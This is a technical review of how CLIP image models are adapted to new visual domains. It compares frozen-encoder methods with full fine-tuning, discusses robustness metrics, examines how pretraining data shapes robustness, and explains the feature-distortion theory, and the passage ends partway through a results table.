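# Adapting frozen CLIP to unseen domains: what freezing the encoder preserves and what it costs

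## How CLIP classifies images, and how adaptation and robustness are measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks from OpenAI that match images with text. Because a CLIP model can compare a picture with any written description, it can sort pictures into categories without labelled examples of them. Its accuracy holds up fairly well across photographs, paintings and sketches. Training the model further on labelled examples from one job, such as naming the animals in wildlife-camera photos, usually improves its accuracy on that job but often lowers it on pictures from other sources. Another approach is to freeze the pretrained network and train only small parts around it. Freezing preserves what the network already does well, but also limits it to what it learned in its original training.

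### Two encoders trained on captions

An encoder, or backbone, is a network that turns an input into a vector, a list of numbers also called the input's features. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tried two kinds of image encoder, convolutional networks (ResNets) and Vision Transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process the patches as a sequence. Many later papers use the transformers, such as ViT-B/16 (smaller, with 16-pixel patches) and ViT-L/14 (larger, with 14-pixel patches). The team trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text, which they gathered from the internet by searching for 500,000 words and phrases and keeping at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each.

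The team first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, found this slow, and switched to an easier task: given N images and N texts, work out which text belongs to which image. Of the N × N possible pairings, N are real. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers the similarity of all the others, which is why the method has the name contrastive. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation*, write the loss for the image side as

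L(image→text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ]

Here vᵢ and tᵢ are the vectors of the i-th image and the i-th text, and τ is the temperature, a learned number that controls how much differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right text among all N texts in the batch. A second term swaps the roles of image and text, and training minimises the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own text and 32,767 others.

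### Classifying without training examples

Once trained, CLIP can classify images without further training. Each class name is inserted into a template to make a phrase such as "a photo of a lemon", and the text encoder turns that phrase into a vector. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector, and CLIP predicts the class whose text vector has the largest dot product with it. CLIP scales all vectors to length one, so this dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them.

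The table works through three classes. All its vectors are invented, and real ones have several hundred entries.

| Class | Class vector | Score for a photo with vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Score for a sketch with vector (0.28, 0.96, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| banana | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| bus | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.22 |

For the photo, the lemon score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, well above the banana score. The sketch shows the same fruit in a different style, which moves the image vector but not the class vectors, and the lemon score is now only 0.03 higher than the banana score. A slightly larger move would have caused an error. Adaptation can change how the encoder places images, or it can change the class vectors.

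With the class vectors as the columns of a matrix W, the scores are f(x) = g(x)ᵀW, where g(x) is the image vector. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, use this form to show that zero-shot CLIP, meaning CLIP as released, is a linear classifier whose weights come from words. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy by using the "a photo of a" template instead of the bare class name, and another 3.5 by averaging the text vectors from 80 templates. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

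### Which weights change

Methods of adapting CLIP differ first of all in the weights they update.

| Way of adapting | Pretrained weights of the image encoder | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | unchanged | nothing |
| Linear probe | unchanged | the classifier matrix W |
| Prompt learning | unchanged | a few vectors fed to an encoder along with its normal input |
| Adapter | unchanged | small added layers |
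| LoRA | unchanged, but with a trained low-rank matrix added to them | the low-rank matrix |
| Side network | unchanged | a small network running beside the encoder |
| Full fine-tuning | all change | the whole image encoder, usually W, sometimes the text encoder |

Prompts, adapters and LoRA are all called parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), a loose term for methods that train few parameters. CoOp, an early prompt method that Li and colleagues describe, replaces the hand-written words around the class name with trainable vectors and keeps all of CLIP's pretrained weights fixed. In the lemon example, it would move the class vectors but not the vectors for the photo and the sketch. LoRA only partly freezes the encoder. It keeps the original weight matrices fixed during training but adds trained matrices to them, and the image is processed with the sum, so its features change. After training,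 each added matrix can be merged with the original into a single matrix.

The word "frozen" therefore describes only the encoder, not the whole classifier. A linear probe on a frozen encoder can replace every entry of W without using the class names. Chi, Gu and colleagues (2025) train much more in *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation*. They freeze both of CLIP's encoders, but they train a second network that takes the image as input, adjust the text vectors, and combine everything with further trained parts. A result for "frozen CLIP" can come from a classifier with many trained parts, and two such results may not be comparable.

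### The test sets

A domain is one source or style of data, such as sketches or the images from one hospital or one camera. In-distribution (ID) test data come from the same source as the data used for adaptation, and out-of-distribution (OOD) test data come from a different one. Wortsman and colleagues call these "reference" and "shifted" data instead, because zero-shot CLIP was not trained on the reference data, so they are not in-distribution for it. The usual labels are fine if readers remember that they refer to the adaptation data, not CLIP's pretraining data.

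ImageNet serves as the ID set for five variants:

- ImageNet-V2 is a later reproduction of the original test set by the same collection procedure.
- ImageNet-R has paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet Sketch has sketches of the ImageNet classes.
- ObjectNet shows everyday objects in varied scenes, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A contains natural images of 200 classes that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

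Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced the DomainNet dataset in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*. It holds about 600,000 images of 345 kinds of object in six domains: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings from an online game, photographs and sketches. Researchers typically train models on some domains and test them on another.

These collections vary style more than circumstance. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected shifts that arise when people deploy models, and four of their ten datasets matter for CLIP:

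- iWildCam asks for the species (or "empty") in photos from 323 wildlife cameras, with 182 classes and test cameras that do not appear in training.
- FMoW asks for the land use in a satellite image, among 62 categories, and trains on images from before 2013 and tests on images from 2016 onwards.
- Camelyon17 asks whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour, and trains on three hospitals and tests on another whose slides look the most distinctive.
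- PovertyMap asks for a numerical index of household wealth from satellite images of countries absent from training.

Accuracy on Camelyon17 can vary widely with the random seed. When Koh and colleagues trained the same baseline network ten times with different seeds, test accuracy averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A two-point gain in a single run is therefore very weak evidence that one method is better than another.

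### Averages that hide failures

Accuracy can hide poor performance on rare classes. Suppose 90 of 100 photos show agoutis and 10 show ocelots, and a classifier labels every photo "agouti". Its accuracy is 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a class's predictions that are right) and recall (the share of a class's examples that the classifier labels correctly). Here it is about 0.95 for agoutis and zero for ocelots. Macro F1, which averages the classes' F1 scores with equal weight, is 0.47. iWildCam uses macro F1 because rare species are often the ones that ecologists most need to monitor. Between familiar and new cameras, the accuracy of Koh and colleagues' standard baseline drops only from 75.7% to 71.6%, but its macro F1 drops from 47.0 to 31.0 out of 100.

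Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group of images. FMoW's groups are five world regions, so a model with 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa scores at most 32.8%, however many images from the Americas the test set contains. PovertyMap, where models predict wealth as a number, uses the lower of two correlations between predicted and true wealth, one for urban areas and one for rural areas. Camelyon17, which has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, uses ordinary accuracy.

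### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on its variants, so a high OOD score may reflect nothing more than a good model. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy but loses 14 points to the shift, against 5 for the first. Their remedy, effective robustness, is the accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ID accuracy would predict:

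ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f))

Acc_ref and Acc_shift are the accuracies of model f on the ID and the OOD test set, and β is a baseline curve. To fit it, Taori and colleagues took 78 models trained only on ImageNet, without robustness techniques, and plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its standard accuracy. They then converted both accuracies to the logit scale, logit(x) = ln(x/(1−x)), and fitted a straight line. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gives the curve as β(x) = expit(w·logit(x) + b), where expit is the inverse of logit, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the line. The line fits ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly (r² of 1.00) and ObjectNet well (0.95). ImageNet-A needs two line segments that meet at the accuracy of a ResNet-50, because its makers chose images that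 this network misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 therefore score near chance on ImageNet-A, while among stronger models shifted accuracy rises very fast with standard accuracy.

Suppose w = 1 and b = −ln 2, so the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 80% ID accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so the baseline predicts odds of 2 to 1 under shift, or 66.7% accuracy. If zero-shot CLIP has 80% ID and 76% OOD accuracy, its effective robustness is 76 − 66.7 = 9.3 points. If adaptation then raises its accuracy to 90% ID and 82% OOD, the ID odds become 9 to 1, the baseline predicts 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%, and effective robustness drops to 0.2 points. It drops even though OOD accuracy rises by 6 points, because the baseline rises by about 15.

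A model's OOD accuracy can rise while its effective robustness falls. When Radford and colleagues trained a linear probe on CLIP's frozen features, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4% on ImageNet and from 70.1% to 75.9% on ImageNet-V2. Yet Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that the probe has no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, while zero-shot CLIP has a great deal. They also tested other pretrained image classifiers after every epoch of training. ID and OOD accuracy rose together, while effective robustness peaked and then declined, reaching zero on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet.

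A user with ImageNet-V2-like pictures would still choose the probe. On other variants, the same probe lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch, even though the encoder was frozen. Effective robustness (ρ) can also make a harmful change look good, because it can rise while in-distribution and OOD accuracy both fall. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy caused by an intervention, and ask for gains in both.

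ρ is harder to interpret when the models have different training data, as zero-shot CLIP and an ImageNet classifier do. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the ID test set came from YFCC. Models that had not trained on the ID data scored lower on it, so the baseline predicted lower OOD accuracy for them. When Shi and colleagues predicted OOD accuracy from both ID sets at once, the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models shrank substantially. CLIP's raw OOD accuracy is unaffected by this problem, but ρ becomes an unreliable measure of how much robustness adaptation destroys, because some of the advantage would disappear simply because the adapted model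 has now seen ImageNet. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes much of CLIP's robustness to its pretraining data.

### The comparison to make

This report compares the ID and OOD accuracy of each adaptation method with that of zero-shot CLIP and full fine-tuning. Both comparisons are necessary because the strength of zero-shot CLIP varies by dataset. It is hard to beat on the ImageNet variants, but Wortsman and colleagues report that its accuracy is below 30% on FMoW and iWildCam. Almost any sensible training beats it on those two datasets, so full fine-tuning is the more informative baseline there.

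Published results disagree on which of the two simplest methods, linear probing or full fine-tuning, is more robust. For CLIP adapted to ImageNet, Wortsman and colleagues measured average accuracy over the five variants at 72.6% for a linear probe and 68.6% for full fine-tuning, both below zero-shot CLIP at 73.4%. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite order across seven fine-tuning strategies and six training domains, with linear probing lowest in OOD robustness (61%) and full fine-tuning highest (73%). The training data may explain part of the disagreement. ImageNet consists of photographs, and in the second study, models trained on photographs, the domain closest to the pretraining data, were less robust (64%) than models trained on infographics (73%) or quick drawings (72%).

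## What the frozen features owe to the pretraining data

A frozen encoder keeps the features it learned in pretraining, so its accuracy on a new domain depends on how it was pretrained. Compared with ordinary ImageNet training, CLIP's pretraining used more images, a wider mix of images, and captions instead of class labels. It may also have included pictures that closely resemble the test sets. Any of these differences could explain CLIP's accuracy on new domains. OpenAI's training set is proprietary, so researchers have tested these explanations by training their own CLIP models on public data.

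### Captions, scale and the mix of images

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its mix of images, captions during training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. To isolate the effect of captions, they traced 463,622 labeled ImageNet training images back to Flickr and collected the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written. A CLIP model trained on these captions and a classifier trained on the class labels fell on roughly the same line of OOD against ID accuracy, and neither came close to the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

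The team also tried removing language from a dataset on which CLIP is robust, 15 million captioned photos from YFCC. They started from an encoder trained on the images alone to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. They then labelled 1.7 million of the photos by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, and trained a classifier on those. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the OOD sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP.

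Different prompts gave no more effective robustness than mixing in random guesses would, and contrastive training on ImageNet alone gave almost none. Dataset size was already an unlikely cause, because Taori and colleagues had found that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. The remaining explanation for CLIP's effective robustness was the mix of images in its pretraining data.

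A later experiment supports the finding on captions, at least for photographs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO, which uses only images, on the same 10 million images with the same architecture. On ImageNet-V2, linear probes scored 53.0% with CLIP and 53.5% with DINO. Captions mattered more for fine distinctions. On a dataset of car models, CLIP scored 74.7% and DINO 54.1%.

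The evidence for drawings is more limited. Liu and colleagues' two robustness tests contain no sketches, and Fang and colleagues' caption-trained model scored only 2.7% on ImageNet Sketch, so low that any benefit from language would be hard to detect.

### Near-copies of the test images

Web data can contain the test images themselves, or close copies. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for them in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. LAION has near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet Sketch, compared with only 0.04% for ImageNet's own training set. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches rose with their similarity to LAION images, from about 35% when LAION had nothing much like them to up to 69% when it had a duplicate.

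To measure how much of CLIP's accuracy came from close copies of test images, researchers removed those copies from the training data and retrained the model. For each test sketch, they deleted every LAION image that resembled it more than the closest ImageNet training image did. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. Accuracy on ImageNet Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, whereas a model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would score about 14%. Close copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

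However, the deletion was narrow. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other animals and objects in the training set. The team noted this and left open whether CLIP could combine the remaining sketches with photographs of dogs.

### Training without any drawings

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the whole style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, ambiguous or renditions (sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures), then used these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of a de-duplicated LAION, or about 16 million images, were renditions. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the training set after the 2023 study had deleted close copies from it.

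The team then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each and tested them on versions of the ImageNet and DomainNet test sets with images of the wrong style removed.

| Training set | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million natural images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

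Removing renditions from CLIP's training data did not reduce accuracy on natural images, but it cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. The model trained only on natural images also kept its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain only photographs. Varied photographs appear to be enough for robustness to other photographs, while most of CLIP's robustness to drawings comes from drawings in its training data. On most rendition sets, the natural-only model was about 0.4 times as accurate as a model trained on an equally large random sample. That ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so more photographs would probably not close the gap.

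### Adding and withholding domains

Removing all renditions at once cannot show whether training on some styles helps with others. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled which styles and classes went into training. They started with the Flickr-captioned ImageNet images and DomainNet's photographs, then added images from DomainNet's five other domains, with captions made from the class names. They set aside 15 of the 345 classes for testing, among them banana, lion and saxophone. For each domain, they tested every model on the same pictures of those 15 classes, with all 345 class names as possible answers.

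For each test domain, they trained CLIP on four mixtures:

- photographs only;
- photographs and the four other domains, with nothing from the test domain;
- photographs and the test domain's images of the other 330 classes (low diversity);
- photographs, the four other domains, and the test domain's images of the other 330 classes (high diversity).

The second mixture tests domain generalisation, which is accuracy in a style absent from training. The last two test compositional generalisation, which is accuracy on new combinations of familiar classes and styles. For example, a model trained on photographs of bananas and sketches of dogs might have to recognise a sketch of a banana. The team also trained models on the high-diversity mixture plus the test domain's images of the 15 classes, as an upper reference. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over three training runs.

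| Training mixture | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Quick drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Test domain withheld, four others added | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Part of test domain, low diversity | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Part of test domain, high diversity | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| High diversity plus the 15 test classes | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

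Training on other styles considerably improved accuracy on clipart and sketches. Sketch accuracy rose from 19.5% to 30.1% without any DomainNet sketches in training, though that is less than half of the way to 44.3%. Clipart and paintings improved sketch accuracy most, while infographics and quick drawings helped little or slightly reduced it. The other domains made practically no difference to accuracy on paintings.

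In the low-diversity setting, adding training images from part of the test domain lowered accuracy in four of the five domains, for example from 20.3% to 17.1% on clipart. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. If every training sketch shows one of 330 classes, the model can learn that sketches always belong to those classes, and it then mislabels a sketch of anything else, such as a banana.

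To check, they replaced the DomainNet sketches with sketches of ImageNet classes that were not among the 345 possible answers. Sketch accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% at low diversity and from 28.1% to 36.9% at high diversity. The model learns something about sketches in general from sketches of other classes, but the benefit disappears when those classes are also possible answers.

In the high-diversity setting, partial exposure lowered accuracy compared with withholding the test domain on sketches (from 30.1% to 28.1%), quick drawings (from 4.8% to 1.7%) and, slightly, infographics, but not on clipart or paintings. The harm also depends on the base data. With CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web images, partial exposure at high diversity gave slightly better results than withholding the domain (51.7% against 51.2% on sketches). At low diversity it still lowered sketch accuracy,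 from 48.3% to 41.7%. The team attributes the reversal at high diversity to the many sketches and clipart images already in CC12M. CLIP's pretraining data also came from the web, so the CC12M result is probably the better guide to CLIP.

In the high-diversity setting, the model correctly classified 50.7% of quick drawings from classes it had trained on in that style, but only 1.7% from the other 15 classes. Removing style words such as "doodle" from the captions brought the image vectors of quick drawings closer to those of other domains, but accuracy on the 15 classes fell to 0.7%. The encoder still produced different intermediate features for quick drawings than for other domains, and used different neurons. It seems to have learned to recognise quick drawings separately, making little use of what it had learned from other pictures of the same objects.

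*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) gives a reason why variety helps. If turning a photograph into a sketch shifts the image vector in the same way for every object, a model that has learned the shift from dogs can apply it to bananas. In the paper's controlled experiments, training on more combinations of concepts pushed models towards this additive structure, while more data without more variety did not. Pretrained CLIP and DINO models performed above chance but imperfectly, which suggests that they only partly have this structure.

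These results help explain why deleting close copies in 2023 reduced accuracy so little. The training data still contained sketches of other objects and photographs of the test classes, and CLIP could combine the two. The results also qualify the finding that language is irrelevant. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures also gained from added domains, but CLIP was consistently more accurate, possibly because its captions held more information than class labels.

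### Distance from ImageNet

Retraining CLIP on data that excludes a domain takes a lot of compute and produces much weaker models than OpenAI's. In *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a released CLIP model on less familiar data in two ways. They were evaluating CLIP-DCA, their own fine-tuning method, which trains CLIP to represent an image's style separately from its class.

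In their first test, they fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet and evaluate it on 33 datasets, each with an OOD score. The score is the average of two numbers. One comes from a classifier designed to measure how far an image lies from its training data, here ImageNet. The other is the probability that CLIP assigns to the dataset's own class names when ImageNet's class names are also options. After full fine-tuning, accuracy tended to fall more, relative to zero-shot CLIP, on datasets with higher scores (r = −0.76). The classifier's number alone barely correlated with the change in accuracy (r = −0.10).

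A high score means that a dataset is far from ImageNet, but it is little evidence that the dataset is far from CLIP's pretraining data. A collection of flower species has the highest score, 90.3, yet zero-shot CLIP classifies 60.1% of it correctly, so CLIP had evidently learned to recognize many of these flowers during pretraining. Fine-tuning on ImageNet reduces the accuracy to 30.8%.

The image part also gives implausible results on unusual pictures. It scores Camelyon17's tissue slides at 0.8 and ImageNet's own validation images at 51.6, which would make the slides more typical of ImageNet. The average therefore predicts fairly well how much ImageNet fine-tuning will reduce accuracy, but it is a poor guide to whether a domain appeared in CLIP's pretraining data.

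### Making CLIP forget a domain

In their second test, Son and colleagues tried to remove knowledge CLIP already had. They continued to train it on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its general abilities. At the same time, they trained a small classifier to distinguish the encoder's features for DomainNet images from its features for random noise, and trained the encoder to make the two indistinguishable to the classifier. Accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches and from 12.1% to 0.3% on its quick drawings. Training on the captioned images alone left sketch accuracy at 57.2%, so the loss came from the unlearning.

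The team then adapted the original and the unlearned model to ImageNet and tested both on other datasets. The most informative test used the sketches in PACS, a benchmark with seven classes in four styles.

| Method | Accuracy on PACS sketches, original CLIP (%) | Same, after unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 83.3 | 30.0 |
| Adapter | 84.1 | 31.2 |
| CoOp (trained prompts) | 84.0 | 32.2 |
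| Full fine-tuning | 75.9 | 71.1 |

With the original weights, the adapter and the prompts, which both freeze the encoder, kept its accuracy on sketches, while full fine-tuning lost some of it. After unlearning, the encoder had almost nothing useful for the adapter and the prompts to preserve, and full fine-tuning on ImageNet did better than both, bringing accuracy back to 71.1%.

That recovery also suggests that unlearning hid much of the model's knowledge of sketches without erasing it. ImageNet contains very few drawings, so fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught the model to recognize sketches from scratch, although it may have taught some general features of shape. An encoder pretrained without sketches would have had less to recover.

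The forgetting was uneven as well. Accuracy on PACS cartoons fell only from 96.7% to 94.6%, even though the team had used DomainNet's clipart for unlearning. On car models, which have little to do with style, it fell from 52.2% to 30.6%. Unlearning can show how frozen methods fare when an encoder's features do not work for a domain. But an unlearned encoder is not equivalent to one that never trained on the domain, so retraining on filtered data is the better test of that case.

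### Unseen during adaptation, familiar from pretraining

When researchers adapt CLIP to photographs and test it on sketches, the sketches are unseen only in the adaptation data. If OpenAI's pretraining data resemble LAION, they included millions of sketches. High accuracy from a frozen encoder in such a test mostly shows that adaptation preserved what the encoder learned about sketches in pretraining. It is weak evidence that the encoder could handle a style missing from pretraining, because freezing the encoder doesn't teach it new styles.

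Having similar images in the pretraining data does not guarantee useful features either. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP models on some domains of five benchmarks and tested them on the others. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION predicted accuracy only weakly. Alignment, the cosine between the image's vector and the text vector of its correct class, measured before any fine-tuning, was a much better predictor.

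The team discarded the test images with the lowest alignment scores, because many had wrong labels, and split the remaining images at a score of 0.21. Zero-shot CLIP scored 79.0% on the well-aligned images and 48.1% on the poorly aligned ones. The best single adaptation method reached 84.7% and 57.1%. Part of the gap between the two groups follows from the definition, since low alignment with the correct class makes a zero-shot error likely. The poorly aligned images are also harder in general, since even a model that had also trained on the test domains scored 75.8% on them, compared with 91.0% on the well-aligned images.

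However, difficulty cannot explain the low accuracy on poorly aligned wildlife-camera photographs. Zero-shot CLIP scored 4.5% on them, and the best method trained on photographs from other cameras reached 24.9%. When the training data also included images from the test cameras, accuracy was 83.2%. The animals are therefore recognisable, but neither pretraining nor training on photographs from other cameras was enough for CLIP to recognise them.

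## Why full fine-tuning fails outside its training data

Full fine-tuning on one domain often lowers accuracy on another that the pretrained encoder already handled well. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) traced this loss to uneven changes in the encoder. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data more than it changes the features of other inputs. The head, a linear classifier on top of the encoder, adjusts to the changed features and then fits the less-changed ones badly. They call this feature distortion. They proved that it happens in a small linear model, then looked for it in real image classifiers.

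The theory probably explains only part of the damage to CLIP. In the theory, the damage comes mainly from a head that starts out wrong. CLIP can start from a good head made from the class names, but fine-tuning still lowers its accuracy on other domains.

### A linear model of an encoder and its head

The theory replaces the deep network with two layers of multiplication:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The input x is a list of d numbers. The matrix B stands for the encoder and turns x into k features, and the vector v is the head, which turns the features into one output. If the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds their labels, the training loss is the squared error

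L(v, B) = ‖XBᵀv − Y‖²

Kumar and colleagues assume that an ideal encoder B⋆ and an ideal head v⋆ give the right answer in every domain, and that pretraining has produced an encoder B₀ close to B⋆. Linear probing keeps B₀ fixed and trains only the head v. Full fine-tuning trains both v and the encoder B, and they analyze it in the limit of infinitely small steps (gradient flow). The training inputs cover only some of the d directions in input space, so many combinations of v and B fit them perfectly, and the combination that training reaches depends on where it starts.

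The gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder is

∇_B L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

The gradient's last factor is X. If an input u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0, so the gradient multiplied by u is also zero. Training therefore never changes the features of u, Bu, from their pretrained values. The features of inputs that overlap with the training data generally do change.

The head and the encoder also change together. In two-layer linear networks trained with gradient flow, vvᵀ − BBᵀ is known to stay constant. So if the head grows, the encoder must grow too, and it can do so only in directions that the training data cover.

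### A worked example

Suppose each input has two numbers and the encoder produces one feature, so the head v is a single number. The target weights are (0.8, 0.6), and pretraining has found perfect features, B₀ = (0.8, 0.6), so the correct head is v = 1. The only training input is (1, 0), with label 0.8. The test input is (0, 1), with correct output 0.6.

Linear probing solves v × 0.8 = 0.8, which gives v = 1. With this value, it correctly predicts 0.6 on the test input and is also correct on every other input.

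Fine-tuning both layers from v = 0 changes B₁, the first entry of B, but leaves the second entry at 0.6 because the training input has a zero in that position. Training conserves v² − B₁², which starts at 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. It ends when the model fits its one example, so vB₁ = 0.8. These two equations give B₁ ≈ 1.087 and v ≈ 0.736. On the test input, the model predicts 0.736 × 0.6 ≈ 0.44, well below 0.6.

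The head stopped short of 1 because the growth of B₁ supplied part of the output on the training input. That growth contributed nothing on the test input, so the output there fell short. If fine-tuning starts from the probed head, v = 1, the model already fits its training example, so both gradients are zero and the weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues call this method of probing first and then fine-tuning LP-FT.

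### The error that training cannot remove

The main result, Theorem 3.3, puts a floor under the OOD error of fine-tuning at every moment t of training:

√L_ood(t) ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

- L_ood(t) is the mean squared error on OOD data.
- Σ describes how OOD inputs spread over the d directions. Its smallest singular value, σ_min(Σ), is above zero only if they reach every direction, including those missing from training.
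- R₀ is the set of directions that the pretrained encoder responds to, and S⊥ is the set at right angles to all training inputs. The cosine is zero if some feature depends on training directions alone.
- φ measures how wrong the head is at the start, with φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²| for a starting head v₀.
- w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆ holds the target weights, and ε is a limit on how far B₀ is from B⋆.

Fine-tuning therefore has an OOD error that neither longer training nor earlier stopping can remove when the features are good, the shift is large and the starting head is bad. In the worked example, with OOD inputs spread evenly over all directions, the lower bound on this error is 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15. The root-mean-square error at the end of training is about 0.158, very close to the bound.

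The proof shows that if the head starts far from v⋆, fine-tuning must fail either in the directions absent from training or on the inputs that training covers. In the absent directions, the features are still those of B₀, so low error there requires a head close to v⋆. A head that starts far from v⋆ can get close only by changing a lot, which forces a large change in the features that training does reach and makes the predictions on those inputs wrong.

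The lower bound includes the term −ε, so it falls as the pretrained features get worse and eventually drops below zero, where it holds trivially. The theorem therefore gives no reason to avoid fine-tuning a poor encoder.

By Theorem 3.5, the ratio of linear probing's OOD error to fine-tuning's goes to zero as B₀ approaches B⋆, no matter when fine-tuning stops. The result requires enough training examples to cover the ID directions, and it excludes special cases in which the features are exactly aligned with the training directions or orthogonal to them.

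On ID data, however, fine-tuning almost surely ends with a lower error than probing if it converges and the pretrained features cannot express the target exactly (Proposition 3.6). Suppose the features are (0.6, 0.8), the target is still (0.8, 0.6), and the training data include both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best probe has v = 0.96 and predicts 0.58 and 0.77, but the labels are 0.8 and 0.6. Fine-tuning can fit both labels because it can change both entries of B.

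LP-FT is meant to combine the two advantages, but its proof covers only perfect features, where linear probing alone already has zero OOD error. Kumar and colleagues did not find an upper bound on LP-FT's error with imperfect features, which is the case that matters in practice.

### Ten distribution shifts

To see whether real networks behave this way, the team adapted pretrained encoders to six datasets and tested them on ten OOD sets. Five of these tests used CLIP, and the other five used MoCo, which learns from images without labels or captions. Fine-tuning started from a randomly initialized head, and the team chose training settings by ID accuracy alone.

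Living-17 and Entity-30 change the subtypes within each class between training and testing. For example, a model might train on black bears and sloth bears, then be tested on brown bears and polar bears. CIFAR-10 and STL contain images of everyday objects and animals, and CIFAR-10.1 is a later reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Adaptation data → test data | Encoder | OOD accuracy, full fine-tuning (%) | OOD accuracy, linear probe (%) |
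|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches → photographs, clipart, paintings | CLIP | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-R | CLIP | 52.4 | 70.6 |
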